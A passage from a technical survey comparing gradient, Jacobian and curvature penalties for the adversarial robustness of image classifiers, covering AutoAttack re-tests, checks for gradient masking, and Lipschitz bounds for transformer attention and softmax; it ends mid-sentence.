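The Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the distance on CIFAR-10 without lowering clean accuracy, and adding adversarial training increased it further on all three datasets. Stronger penalties soon stopped helping. On CIFAR-10, raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 86.3% to 81.5% and slightly reduced the distance.

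The comparison with adversarial training is weak evidence, because the version tested hardly worked. It added DeepFool examples, which lie only just beyond the decision boundary, to the training batches. When they made up half of each batch, the digit network became less robust than with ordinary training. The Jacobian penalty's advantage over the cross-Lipschitz penalty is also doubtful, because the two penalties have equivalent solutions at matching strengths and Jakubovitz and Giryes tested each at only one strength.

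Their measurements of the Jacobian on digits give two further reasons for caution. The penalty lowered the average Frobenius norm from 0.14 to 0.0315, a factor of 4.4, but increased the distance to adversarial examples by a factor of only 1.7, so the margins probably shrank by more than half. The average norm was also 75% higher at the adversarial examples, at 0.055, than at the original images. In the ordinary network, the increase was 34%. Penalising the norm at the training images reduced it everywhere they measured, but most at the original images.

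The Jacobian penalty again did better than the other methods under FGSM. Under JSMA, it did best on CIFAR-10, but the input-gradient penalty did better on digits. Jakubovitz and Giryes attribute this to the type of change JSMA makes. Altering $n$ pixels by an amount $A$ gives an L2 distance of $\sqrt{n}\,|A|$, so a network that resists small L2 changes may still fail when an attack changes a few pixels by a large amount.

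Hoffman and colleagues tested the random-projection penalty on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The norms in this table are averages over test images. Dropout means switching off random units during training.

| Training | Digits: clean | Digits: norm | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
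| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 | 78.6% | 5.2 |

The penalty reduced the Jacobian's norm about thirtyfold on both datasets. It lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and did not lower it on digits. Dropout raised both accuracy and the norm on CIFAR-10, so a network can become more accurate while becoming more sensitive. As in the previous experiment, the penalty improved robustness much less than it reduced the norm. Hoffman and colleagues found that the penalty could typically double the distance to adversarial examples before clean accuracy fell much.

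Hoffman and colleagues attacked the networks with FGSM, PGD with steps of 1/255, and the Carlini–Wagner attack. On digits, the penalty protected the network better than adversarial training, and combining the two was better still. However, their adversarial training used single FGSM steps of at most 0.01, while the PGD attack could change each pixel by up to 32/255, or 0.125. On CIFAR-10, the combination gave mixed results under strong PGD attacks. The researchers suspected that PGD overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and they found the Carlini–Wagner attack more effective. For the 18-layer network, that attack still failed on some images, no matter how large a change it could make. They had not tuned its settings, so the network may not be robust on these images.

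The ImageNet test also used an 18-layer network, with a single run for each value of $\lambda$. The penalty improved accuracy under PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack but made no visible difference under random noise, perhaps because the ordinary network already tolerated noise well.

### Penalties on every layer

A Jacobian penalty on the whole network leaves individual layers free to be steep, as long as other layers compensate. Some researchers have therefore penalised the layers as well. Hoffman and colleagues describe an early version from 2014, in which Gu and Rigazio penalised each layer separately to save computation. They also cite later researchers who found that this lowered clean accuracy and made the network only slightly more robust. Jakubovitz and Giryes tried penalising the sensitivity of an earlier layer instead of the logits. On digits, the DeepFool distance fell from 34.2%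 to 28.2% when they moved the penalty back one layer, and to 23.2% with two. The unpenalised final layers could undo part of the penalty's effect.

Martnishn and Anderson (2026), in *Layer-Wise Derivative Controlled Networks*, penalise all layers together. Their network replaces ReLU with polynomials of degree three whose coefficients it learns. If $W_l$ is the weight matrix of layer $l$, and $D_l$ is the diagonal matrix of activation slopes at the current input, then the Jacobian of that layer's output with respect to the network's input is

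$$S_l = D_l W_l S_{l-1}.$$

The network computes these matrices from the first layer to the last, alongside its ordinary output, and the penalty is the sum of $\lVert S_l \rVert_F^2$ over all layers. The last term of this sum is the usual Jacobian penalty. Martnishn and Anderson call the method differential regularisation, or DREG, and say that it takes about as much computation as an ordinary forward pass. This can't be right for images, because $S_{l-1}$ has one column per input value, so the update multiplies the work of an ordinary pass by roughly the number of input values. For a digit image that factor is 784, while ten backward passes would give the exact Jacobian of the logits.

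They prove that if $\lVert D_l W_l \rVert_F^2$ is at most $\gamma_l$ for each layer, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most the product of the $\sqrt{\gamma_l}$. This is the layer-product bound with Frobenius norms in place of spectral norms. Training does not ensure that the condition holds, for two reasons. First, the condition must hold at every input, but the penalty applies only to training inputs, and the slope of a cubic polynomial grows without limit. Second, the penalty applies to the accumulated matrices $S_l$, not to the individual layers. If two layers have slopes of 0.1 and 10, the accumulated slopes are 0.1 and 1. Neither is large, even though the second layer multiplies distances by 10.

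The main test measured input gradients on handwritten digits. The table shows the largest ReLU network, with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units. Spectral normalisation rescales each weight matrix so that its spectral norm is at most 1.

| Training | Accuracy | Mean gradient norm | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.97% | 0.102 | 3.63 | 8.35 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 97.88% | 0.108 | 3.76 | 9.06 |
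| DREG | 97.24% | 0.082 | 1.68 | 2.97 |
| Spectral normalisation | 95.90% | 0.082 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

DREG more than halved the largest gradients. Spectral normalisation reduced them further but lowered accuracy more. The input-gradient penalty had no visible effect, even on the quantity it penalises, so its weight was probably far too small. The largest gradients probably occur mostly on the roughly 2% of digits that are misclassified, because the input gradient shrinks when the network is confident in the correct answer, and on these digits it is not.

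The 99th percentile fell in all 24 matched comparisons, across four network sizes, two activation functions and three random starts. But the largest gradient, which matters more for the Lipschitz constant, did not always fall. In the polynomial network with layers of 128 and 64 units, it rose from 12.5 to 19.7.

Martnishn and Anderson attacked CIFAR-10 networks using ten-step PGD with an L∞ size of 8/255. A network with polynomial activations and DREG in its final layers was 1.04 percentage points more accurate under attack than one with ordinary final layers of the same size. Average accuracy rose more, from 61.5% to 63.8%, across 19 kinds of natural corruption such as noise, blur and fog. The two networks differ in both activation and penalty, so the comparison cannot isolate DREG's contribution.

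A follow-up by Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, tested the penalty with standard activations, but changed its formula to

$$\frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \lVert D_l W_l \rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. This version measures each layer's own slope and does not accumulate Jacobians, so it takes little computation. For ReLU, the slopes are 0 or 1, which makes the penalty a form of weight decay that skips the units that are off. It also has a direct link to the Jacobian. A product of $L$ positive numbers is at most the $L$-th power of their average, so if the penalty at some input is $R$, the spectral norm of the Jacobian there is at most $R^{L/2}$. With three layers and $R = 4$, the norm is at most 8. This holds only at that input, and it inherits the looseness of the layer product.

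Martnishn trained 960 small fully connected networks, using every combination of six regularisation methods, four activation functions, eight datasets and five random starts. The datasets contained images, text, tables and heart signals. The average test accuracy was 76.70% with DREG, 76.55% with dropout, 76.43% with spectral normalisation and 76.27% with no regularisation. DREG's lead over dropout and spectral normalisation was not statistically significant. Its lead was largest, at 1.29 points over the average of the other methods, on a set of 3,500 digits of which 40% had wrong labels. The results are evidence that DREG can improve accuracy on small or noisy datasets. The experiment included no adversarial attacks, and Martnishn warns against applying its conclusions to them.

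### Penalties in selected directions

*Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019) trains a network's Jacobian to resemble an image, while curvature penalties limit how quickly the derivatives change. *Robustness of Agentic AI Systems via Adversarially-Aligned Jacobian Regularization* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2026) proposes penalising the Jacobian only in the directions an attacker would choose. The method is meant for AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf.

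The simplest directional penalty takes a unit vector $d$ from an attack and penalises $\lVert J d \rVert_2^2$. For the $2 \times 2$ Jacobian above, an attacker who wants to change the answer moves the second coordinate, so $d = (0, 1)$. Then $Jd = (1, -1)$ and the penalty is 2, compared with 20 for the squared Frobenius norm. The penalty doesn't restrict the network's response to the first coordinate, which cannot change its answer, so it should reduce accuracy less than shrinking the whole Jacobian.

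The penalty limits the slope only along $d$, so training can lower the penalty by turning the steepest direction away from $d$ without making the network any flatter. Preventing this means rerunning the attack to find a new $d$ whenever the weights change, which brings back much of the computation of adversarial training.

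## Re-tests with stronger attacks

A successful attack disproves robustness, because it produces an altered picture that the network gets wrong and that anyone can check. A failed attack is much weaker evidence for robustness, because it may have missed such a picture within the permitted distance. The robust accuracies of networks with gradient or Jacobian penalties are nearly all based on failed attacks, and these penalties can make an attack fail without making the network more robust.

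### How a small gradient can hide a steep rise

Gradient attacks such as PGD follow the input gradient. A gradient penalty shrinks that gradient, but only at the training images. Training can therefore lower the penalty by flattening the loss at each image while leaving it steep a short distance away.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, calculated how little a small gradient helps if the curvature stays high. Let $g$ be the input gradient, $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and $c$ the amount by which the loss must rise before the network's answer changes. If the loss is quadratic near the picture, the L2 distance to the nearest adversarial example is at least

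$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\lVert g \rVert_2^2}} - 1\right),$$

and it equals this value if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. Take $c = 0.6$ and $\nu = 100$. With a gradient norm of 0.1, a linear approximation puts the nearest adversarial example at a distance of 6, but the formula gives 0.1085. Shrinking the gradient tenfold moves the linear prediction to 60 and the result of the formula only to 0.1094.

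Finlay and Oberman point out that in ReLU networks the rise can also lie beyond a kink. In the earlier example with the margin $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(100x - 1)$, PGD has no direction to follow from $x = 0$ because the slope there is zero.

Large logits can mask gradients too. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. PGD on the cross-entropy loss lowered the accuracy only to 78.9%, because almost every entry of the gradient rounded to zero. Dividing all logits by a constant made PGD far more effective. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy to 40.2%.

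### Checks for gradient masking

Researchers commonly use four checks:

- They run an attack that needs no gradients. If it succeeds more often than a gradient attack, the gradients are misleading.
- They increase the number of steps and random restarts until robust accuracy stops falling.
- They enlarge the permitted change until robust accuracy reaches zero.
- They try adversarial examples made for a different network. These should work less well than a direct attack.

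The first check revealed a weakness in a network whose activation function makes its output jump. Its designers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but in Croce and Hein's tests the best gradient attack lowered this to 32.3% and the gradient-free Square Attack to 20.4%.

The effect of extra steps also depends on curvature, because one step already finds most of the adversarial examples when the loss surface is nearly linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with perturbations of L∞ size 4/255. Its accuracy was 38.0% under single-step FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After further training on adversarial examples, which reduced the curvature, its accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD.

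The third check works because an attacker who can change every colour value by half its range can turn every picture the same uniform grey. A ten-class network can then classify only about a tenth of a balanced test set correctly. The Carlini–Wagner attack in Hoffman and colleagues' experiments failed this check, which suggests a problem with the attack.

### The AutoAttack re-tests

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences that involve no randomness. For 48 of them, they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight.

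The re-tests included three methods that penalise derivatives or their changes. JARN (Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks) trains the input gradient to resemble a picture. CURE (curvature regularisation) penalises changes in the gradient near each picture, and local linearity regularisation penalises the error of the linear approximation. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for L∞ attacks of size 8/255, except for TRADES, which was tested at 0.031.

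| Training | Unaltered | Robust, as reported | Robust, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JARN | 93.79% | 15.5% | 0.26% |
| CURE, 18-layer network | 80.41% | 36.3% | 33.70% |
| CURE, wide 28-layer network | 83.11% | 41.4% | 38.50% |
| Local linearity regularisation | 86.28% | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% |

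Adversarial training and TRADES each lost about three points, so a drop of that size is normal even for methods that work. CURE lost no more than that, but JARN lost almost all of its robustness.

### JARN: a gradient that looks like a picture

When displayed as an image, the input gradient of an adversarially trained network loosely resembles the original picture, while that of an ordinary network looks like noise. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* tests whether training a network to produce this resemblance also makes it robust. Despite its name, the method works on the input gradient $g$, not the Jacobian of the logits.

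JARN borrows its training scheme from image generators. A small adaptor network $A$ converts the gradient into the colour range of a picture, and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that what it receives is a real training picture. The classifier minimises

$$\mathrm{loss}(x,y) + \lambda\Big[\log D(x) + \log\big(1 - D(A(g))\big)\Big],$$

while the discriminator is trained to maximise the part in square brackets. The classifier's loss therefore falls when the discriminator mistakes the converted gradient for a picture. Using this penalty only in the last quarter of training gave similar robustness to using it throughout.

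This loss does not require a small gradient, since the adaptor can rescale a large one. The theory behind JARN is also weak support. It relies on a theorem that a linear estimate of the distance to the decision boundary is *at most* the alignment between gradient and picture plus a further term. Better alignment therefore raises an upper bound on robustness, but a network's actual robustness can be far below that bound.

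In the original tests, JARN's accuracy was 50.0% after five steps of PGD, 27.6% after ten and 15.5% after twenty, so it was still falling quickly when the tests stopped. Croce and Hein retrained the network from the published code and measured an accuracy of 1.89% under ordinary PGD with 100 steps and five restarts, and 0.26% under AutoAttack.

Taking more PGD steps revealed this, but two of the usual checks would have missed it. The JARN paper tried adversarial examples made for other networks, found them weaker than the direct attack of 20 PGD steps, and concluded that JARN did not rely on gradient masking. But this comparison doesn't show that 20 steps were enough. Square Attack would have missed the problem too, since it left 71.4% of the answers correct.

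Two of JARN's other results have not been re-tested with AutoAttack. Combined with single-step adversarial training, JARN had a reported robust accuracy of 46.7%, compared with 45.9% for seven-step adversarial training, and each round of training took less than half as long. On handwritten digits, JARN alone reportedly kept 98.1% accuracy under an L∞ attack of size 0.3. This is probably an overestimate, because the best of the nine digit networks that Croce and Hein tested reached 93.96%.

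### CURE: penalising changes in the gradient

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss. To test whether the lower curvature causes the robustness, they penalised curvature directly, without training on adversarial examples.

Their starting point was the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian $H$. This equals the average of $\lVert Hz \rVert_2^2$ over random Gaussian vectors $z$, but estimating it well would take many vectors per picture. They therefore chose a single direction in which the curvature is usually high, the sign of the gradient, rescaled to length 1. A finite difference replaces the Hessian, which gives the penalty

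$$\lVert \nabla \mathrm{loss}(x + hz) - \nabla \mathrm{loss}(x) \rVert_2^2, \qquad z = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)}{\lVert \mathrm{sign}(g) \rVert_2}.$$

Measurements supported this choice of direction. The average cosine of the angle between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial training, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

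The distance $h$ determines which rises in the loss CURE's penalty can detect. Suppose the loss near a picture at $x = 0$ is $0.1x + \mathrm{ReLU}(100x - 1)$. A squared gradient penalty at the picture is 0.01. With $h = 0.02$, CURE compares a slope of 0.1 with one of 100.1, and its penalty is 10,000. With $h = 0.005$, both points lie before the kink at $x = 0.01$, and the penalty is zero. CURE also fails if the gradient at the picture is exactly zero, because $z$ has no direction.

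CURE needs two backward passes per training step, while strong adversarial training needs around ten. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied it for 20 rounds to networks that had completed ordinary training. On the wide network, raising PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered robust accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. Robust accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA, an attack that estimates slopes from loss values alone. In Croce and Hein's re-test, Square Attack was again weaker than the gradient attacks, so there is no sign of serious masking.

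The re-test therefore supports the claim that lower curvature accounts for much of the benefit of adversarial training, though the penalty may also have changed the margins or the size of the gradient. However, the better CURE network is still 5.5 points less robust than the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues.

### Local linearity regularisation

CURE examines one point near each picture. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, search the whole permitted neighbourhood for the place where the linear approximation is worst. They define

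$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \big| \mathrm{loss}(x+\delta) - \mathrm{loss}(x) - \delta \cdot g \big|$$

and minimise

$$\mathrm{loss}(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\epsilon, x) + \mu\,\lvert \delta^* \cdot g \rvert ,$$

where $\delta^*$ is the change at which the maximum occurs. The two penalties mirror a simple bound. No permitted change $\delta$ can alter the loss by more than $\lvert \delta \cdot g \rvert + \gamma(\epsilon, x)$, because the first term is the linear prediction and the second is its largest possible error.

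For the loss $0.1x + \mathrm{ReLU}(100x - 1)$ at $x = 0$ and $\epsilon = 0.03$, the linear approximation gives a rise of only 0.003 at the edge of the neighbourhood, but $\gamma$ is 2. The penalty would include this extra rise even if the gradient at $x = 0$ were zero. In practice, training searches for the maximum with a few gradient steps and would miss it if those steps started and stayed before the kink, so the bound is not a certificate.

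Qin and colleagues developed the method after adversarial training with few attack steps failed. When they trained CIFAR-10 networks against one or two steps of PGD, $\gamma$ was around 10 and a strong attack reduced accuracy to 0%. With four steps, $\gamma$ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was 45.9%. Using 16 steps added only 0.2 points. Penalising $\gamma$ alone gave 44.5% with a two-step search, so two steps were enough to train a robust network when the search maximised nonlinearity instead of the loss.

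In their main comparison, Qin and colleagues used a 40-layer network with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Their weaker attack targeted whichever wrong class was currently closest, while their stronger one targeted every wrong class separately.

| Training | Unaltered | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
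| TRADES | 88.11% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| Local linearity regularisation | 86.28% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training ranked first under the weaker attack but third under the stronger one. A weak attack can therefore make even a standard defence look better than it is, and the ranking of methods can depend on the attack. AutoAttack measured the local linearity network's accuracy at 52.84%, almost the same as the original figure. It was the only one of the 49 networks whose reported accuracy AutoAttack did not lower. Its original evaluation was unusually thorough, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

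Training details also affect robust accuracy. Under the stronger attack, the published CURE network had a robust accuracy of 37.6%, eight percentage points lower than Qin and colleagues' own version, which used a different activation function and learning-rate schedule. This difference is larger than the gap between CURE and adversarial training in the table.

On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 47.0% at 4/255, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. They tested on 1,000 pictures and used only the weaker kind of attack because trying all 1,000 classes would have taken too long. Croce and Hein did not re-test this network.

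Later work has used similar penalties for other purposes. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* penalises the error of the linear approximation to keep single-step adversarial training from collapsing. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) replaces the search with a provable upper bound on curvature. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the curvature bound for the whole network is the sum of the layers' bounds. Penalising this bound limits how much the gradient can change everywhere, including at points the search did not cover.

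### The leaderboard and the missing re-tests

In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard had 99 entries for L∞ attacks of size 8/255. The most robust was an adversarially trained 94-layer network, with 93.68% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 73.71% under attack. Local linearity regularisation ranked 69th, the network from Mądry and colleagues 79th, CURE 87th and JARN 97th.

Data and network size explain much of the gap between local linearity regularisation and the leading network, which was trained with 300 million synthetic pictures. The best entry without extra or synthetic data, also adversarially trained, reached 58.09%, about five points more than local linearity regularisation. The lead of almost nine points that local linearity regularisation has over the network from Mądry and colleagues is similarly misleading, since its lead over adversarial training was three points when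 Qin and colleagues compared the two on the same architecture.

AutoAttack's results are still upper bounds on true robust accuracy. One network on the RobustBench leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 71.28% under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% when adversarial examples made for the model it was based on were added. To limit such overestimates, *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, generally admits only networks that have nonzero gradients, make no random choices and run no optimisation while classifying. It also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence.

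Neither the AutoAttack paper nor the leaderboard includes the gradient penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez, the Jacobian penalties of Jakubovitz and Giryes and of Hoffman and colleagues, or the finite-difference penalty of Finlay and Oberman. The closest substitute is a baseline in the JARN paper, a network trained with an input-gradient penalty, which scored 0% under PGD. But this network, like the similar baseline in the TRADES paper, was at least as accurate on unaltered pictures as an ordinary one, so its penalty was probably too weak as well.

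Of the results that have not been re-tested, Finlay and Oberman's 41.3% at 8/255 has the best support, because they checked their network for gradient masking. If a re-test lowered it by three points, as happened with adversarial training, their network would be level with CURE. The early Jacobian experiments used weaker attacks, so the size of their reported gains is much less certain. Newer ImageNet networks trained with gradient regularisation have been tested with AutoAttack.

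## Comparisons across architectures

Gradient penalties have had mixed results on convolutional networks with ReLU, but one came close to matching the robustness of adversarial training on a modern transformer. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained this result on ImageNet using AutoAttack, and traced much of the penalty's success to the activation function.

### A gradient penalty on a transformer

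An image transformer cuts a picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. Attention layers pass information between tokens, and small fully connected networks process each token separately. The Swin Transformer limits attention to windows of neighbouring patches and uses GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU.

The training loss is

$$0.8\,\mathrm{loss}(x,y) + 1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\lVert \nabla_x\,\mathrm{loss}(x,y) \rVert_1 ,$$

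with $\epsilon = 4/255$ and $\sigma = 0.225$. The penalty is proportional to the first-order estimate of how much an L∞ attack of size $\epsilon$ can raise the loss. The factor $1/\sigma$ is there because preprocessing divides all colour values by 0.225 before they reach the network. Relative to the ordinary loss, the penalty has a weight of 1.5, as if the attack had a size of 6/255. Without the square that Ross and Doshi-Velez used, the penalty keeps pushing with the same force when the gradient is already small.

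Training used only unaltered pictures and lasted 100 rounds. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at three L∞ sizes.

| Training | Unaltered | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

Against attacks of size 4/255, the penalty gave 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the computation per batch. The gap in robust accuracy was much smaller at 1/255 and 2/255, but adversarial training used attacks of size 4/255, and training against smaller ones might widen it. Under 100-step PGD, the gap grew with the size of the attack but stayed below ten points up to 32/255.

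A stronger penalty slightly increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues raised its weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowered the weight of the ordinary loss to 0.6, accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 rose to 52.48%, the highest value they found. Accuracy on unaltered images fell to about 76.2%.

The network with a weight of 1.2 passed the usual checks for gradient masking. Doubling the number of attack steps raised AutoAttack's success rate by only 0.02 points, and adding two further attacks raised it by 0.08. The network was 63.59% accurate on adversarial examples made for the adversarially trained network, and 54% accurate under a direct PGD attack. Its accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the permitted change to the input grew.

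The penalised network also had low curvature, although its training loss contains no curvature term. The average spectral norm of the Hessian was about a million in the ordinary network and 0.79 in the penalised one. The adversarially trained network had almost the same value, 0.75, and the same average L2 gradient norm as the penalised network, 0.31. But as a PGD attack moved away from the original pictures, the gradient and the curvature rose faster in the penalised network, which is consistent with its lower robust accuracy.

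Single-step adversarial training with FGSM also uses one input gradient per image, but unlike the gradient penalty, it collapsed. After 57 rounds, a network trained this way was 52% accurate under FGSM but less than 10% accurate under 100-step PGD.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried penalising the gradient's direction instead of its size. Their penalty aligns the gradient of one logit with a map of the picture's edges, using the cosine of the angle between them, whereas JARN used a discriminator. For each picture, the algorithm draws the logit's class at random, favouring classes to which the network assigns high probability. The network reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 76.80% on unaltered pictures. Two similar penalties failed. Training did not converge with the one that used the gradient of the loss. With the one that used absolute values, the gradients resembled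 the edges but their signs flipped rapidly from place to place, and the network was not robust.

### Why the activation function matters

To isolate the effect of smoothness, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50, a convolutional network with ReLU, and made copies with GELU and with SiLU, another smooth function, $t/(1+e^{-t})$. Swapping the activation function reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they retrained all the networks for three rounds to recover it. They then trained each version for 50 rounds, once with the gradient penalty and once with adversarial training. Batch normalisation used fixed statistics throughout. They measured robustness with AutoAttack at 4/255.

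| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: robust | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

A smooth activation raised robust accuracy by more than 23 points in models trained with the gradient penalty, but by less than two in models trained adversarially. With GELU, the penalty gave 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, the same share as in the Swin Transformer. The penalty's success therefore does not seem to depend on attention.

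The likely reason is that a ReLU network's output is continuous in its weights, but its input gradient is not. For example, the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(10x + b)$ at $x = 1$ is off when $b = -10.01$, so its output and slope are both 0. When $b = -9.99$, its output is 0.01 and its slope is 10. The output has hardly changed, but a penalty on the slope has jumped from zero to its full size. Such a penalty has no gradient with respect to the biases of a ReLU network, so gradient descent cannot account for the jump. One weight update can switch many such units, and the penalty may rise even though the update should have lowered it according to its gradient. With GELU, the same change in $b$ moves the slope only from 4.92 to 5.08, and the derivative of the slope with respect to $b$ accounts for this change.

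Adversarial training doesn't have this problem because it lowers the loss at altered pictures, and the loss is continuous. The example also suggests why Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference penalty made ReLU networks more robust. Over a step of 0.01 in $x$, the difference quotient changes from 9 to 10 instead of from 0 to 10.

The experiment does not test this explanation directly. It compares the activation functions at a single penalty strength, and a weaker penalty might have worked better with ReLU.

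The size of the gradient changes drastically at the start of training, and even smooth networks failed when the optimiser was not adaptive or the initial learning rate was too high. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam scale each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. For the Swin Transformer, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a variant of Adam, began with a learning rate of 0.00001, and phased in the penalty over five rounds.

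They also started all ImageNet training from pretrained networks, which cut the training time for a Swin Transformer on eight GPUs from about three weeks to one. The adversarially trained networks also started from pretrained weights, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how well the penalty would work from random weights.

An 18-layer residual network trained with the penalty on CIFAR-10 was 39.60% accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 42.05% for adversarial training. The network trained with the penalty had eight points higher clean accuracy. The paper lists a perturbation size of 4/255 for the adversarial training, half that of the test attack, so stronger adversarial training might have widened the gap under AutoAttack.

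### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Attention differs from the other layers of a transformer because it multiplies its input by itself. If the rows of $X$ are the tokens, one attention unit, or head, computes

$$\mathrm{Attn}(X) = P\,X W_V, \qquad P = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X W_Q W_K^\top X^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices and $d$ is the width of the head. Softmax acts on each row separately, so each row of $P$ consists of positive weights that add up to 1. Each output is an average of the transformed tokens with these weights, and the weights themselves depend on the tokens.

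Two tokens that are single numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are enough to show the problem. With all learned weights equal to 1, the first output is

$$p\,x_1 + (1-p)\,x_2, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x_1(x_1 - x_2)}} .$$

At $x_1 = 0$ both tokens get a weight of 1/2, and the derivative of the output with respect to $x_1$ is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 x_2^2$. This is 25.5 for $x_2 = 10$ and 2,500.5 for $x_2 = 100$, so no constant bounds it for all inputs. The derivative grows with the square of $x_2$ because moving $x_1$ shifts the weights at a rate proportional to $x_2$, and the weights average two values that lie $x_2$ apart. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved the general result in 2021, according to *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025).

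One remedy is to redesign attention. *LipsFormer* (2023) rescales the rows of $XW_Q$, $XW_K$ and $XW_V$ to a length of at most 1, so the attention scores cannot grow with the input. This gives attention a finite Lipschitz constant if the weight matrices are bounded. The other remedy is to keep ordinary attention and control its local constant. Transformers normally rescale tokens before attention, so the inputs are bounded in practice.

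### Softmax and the local constant

Any bound on attention needs the Lipschitz constant of softmax, which researchers had commonly taken to be 1. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that it is 1/2 in every L$p$ norm. If softmax returns the probabilities $s$, its Jacobian is $\mathrm{diag}(s) - ss^\top$, and the absolute values in row $i$ add up to

$$s_i(1-s_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} s_i s_j = 2 s_i (1 - s_i) \le \tfrac12 .$$

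The largest such sum is the matrix's L∞ norm. The matrix is symmetric, so this is also its L1 norm, and a standard inequality extends the bound to all the norms in between. No smaller constant works, because the ratio comes arbitrarily close to 1/2 when two probabilities approach 1/2 and the rest approach zero.

Real networks come close to this worst case. Nair made small random changes to the attention scores of two language models and found ratios of up to 0.4999 in GPT-2 and 0.4995 in Qwen3-8B. If the softmax term dominates the bound in each of 12 layers, replacing 1 with 1/2 shrinks the product across layers by a factor of 4,096. Nair also used the result to tighten the bound for *LipsFormer*, but the largest term in that bound still grows with the square of the number of tokens.

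Yudin and colleagues went further and made the bound depend on the attention weights of the input at hand. Let $A = W_Q W_K^\top/\sqrt d$, and let $M_i$ be the softmax Jacobian for row $i$ of $P$. The norm of the head's Jacobian is then at most

$$\lVert W_V \rVert_2 \Big( \lVert P \rVert_2 + 2\,\lVert X \rVert_2^2\,\lVert A \rVert_2 \max_i \lVert M_i \rVert_2 \Big).$$

They also proved that $\lVert M_i \rVert_2$ is at most

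$$g_1 = p_{(1)}\big(1 - p_{(1)} + p_{(2)}\big),$$

where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two largest weights in the row. This value is 1/2 if two tokens share all the weight equally, $1/N$ if all $N$ tokens have the same weight, and 0 if one token has all of it. Attention is therefore most sensitive when it is torn between two tokens. In a large vision transformer, $g_1$ was on average 3.5% above the true norm, while the limit $2p_{(1)}(1-p_{(1)})$, which follows from the row sums, was 85% above it.

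### SpecFormer: a penalty on the attention weights

Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SpecFormer*, had derived an earlier local bound. For inputs within a distance $\delta$ of $X$, it is

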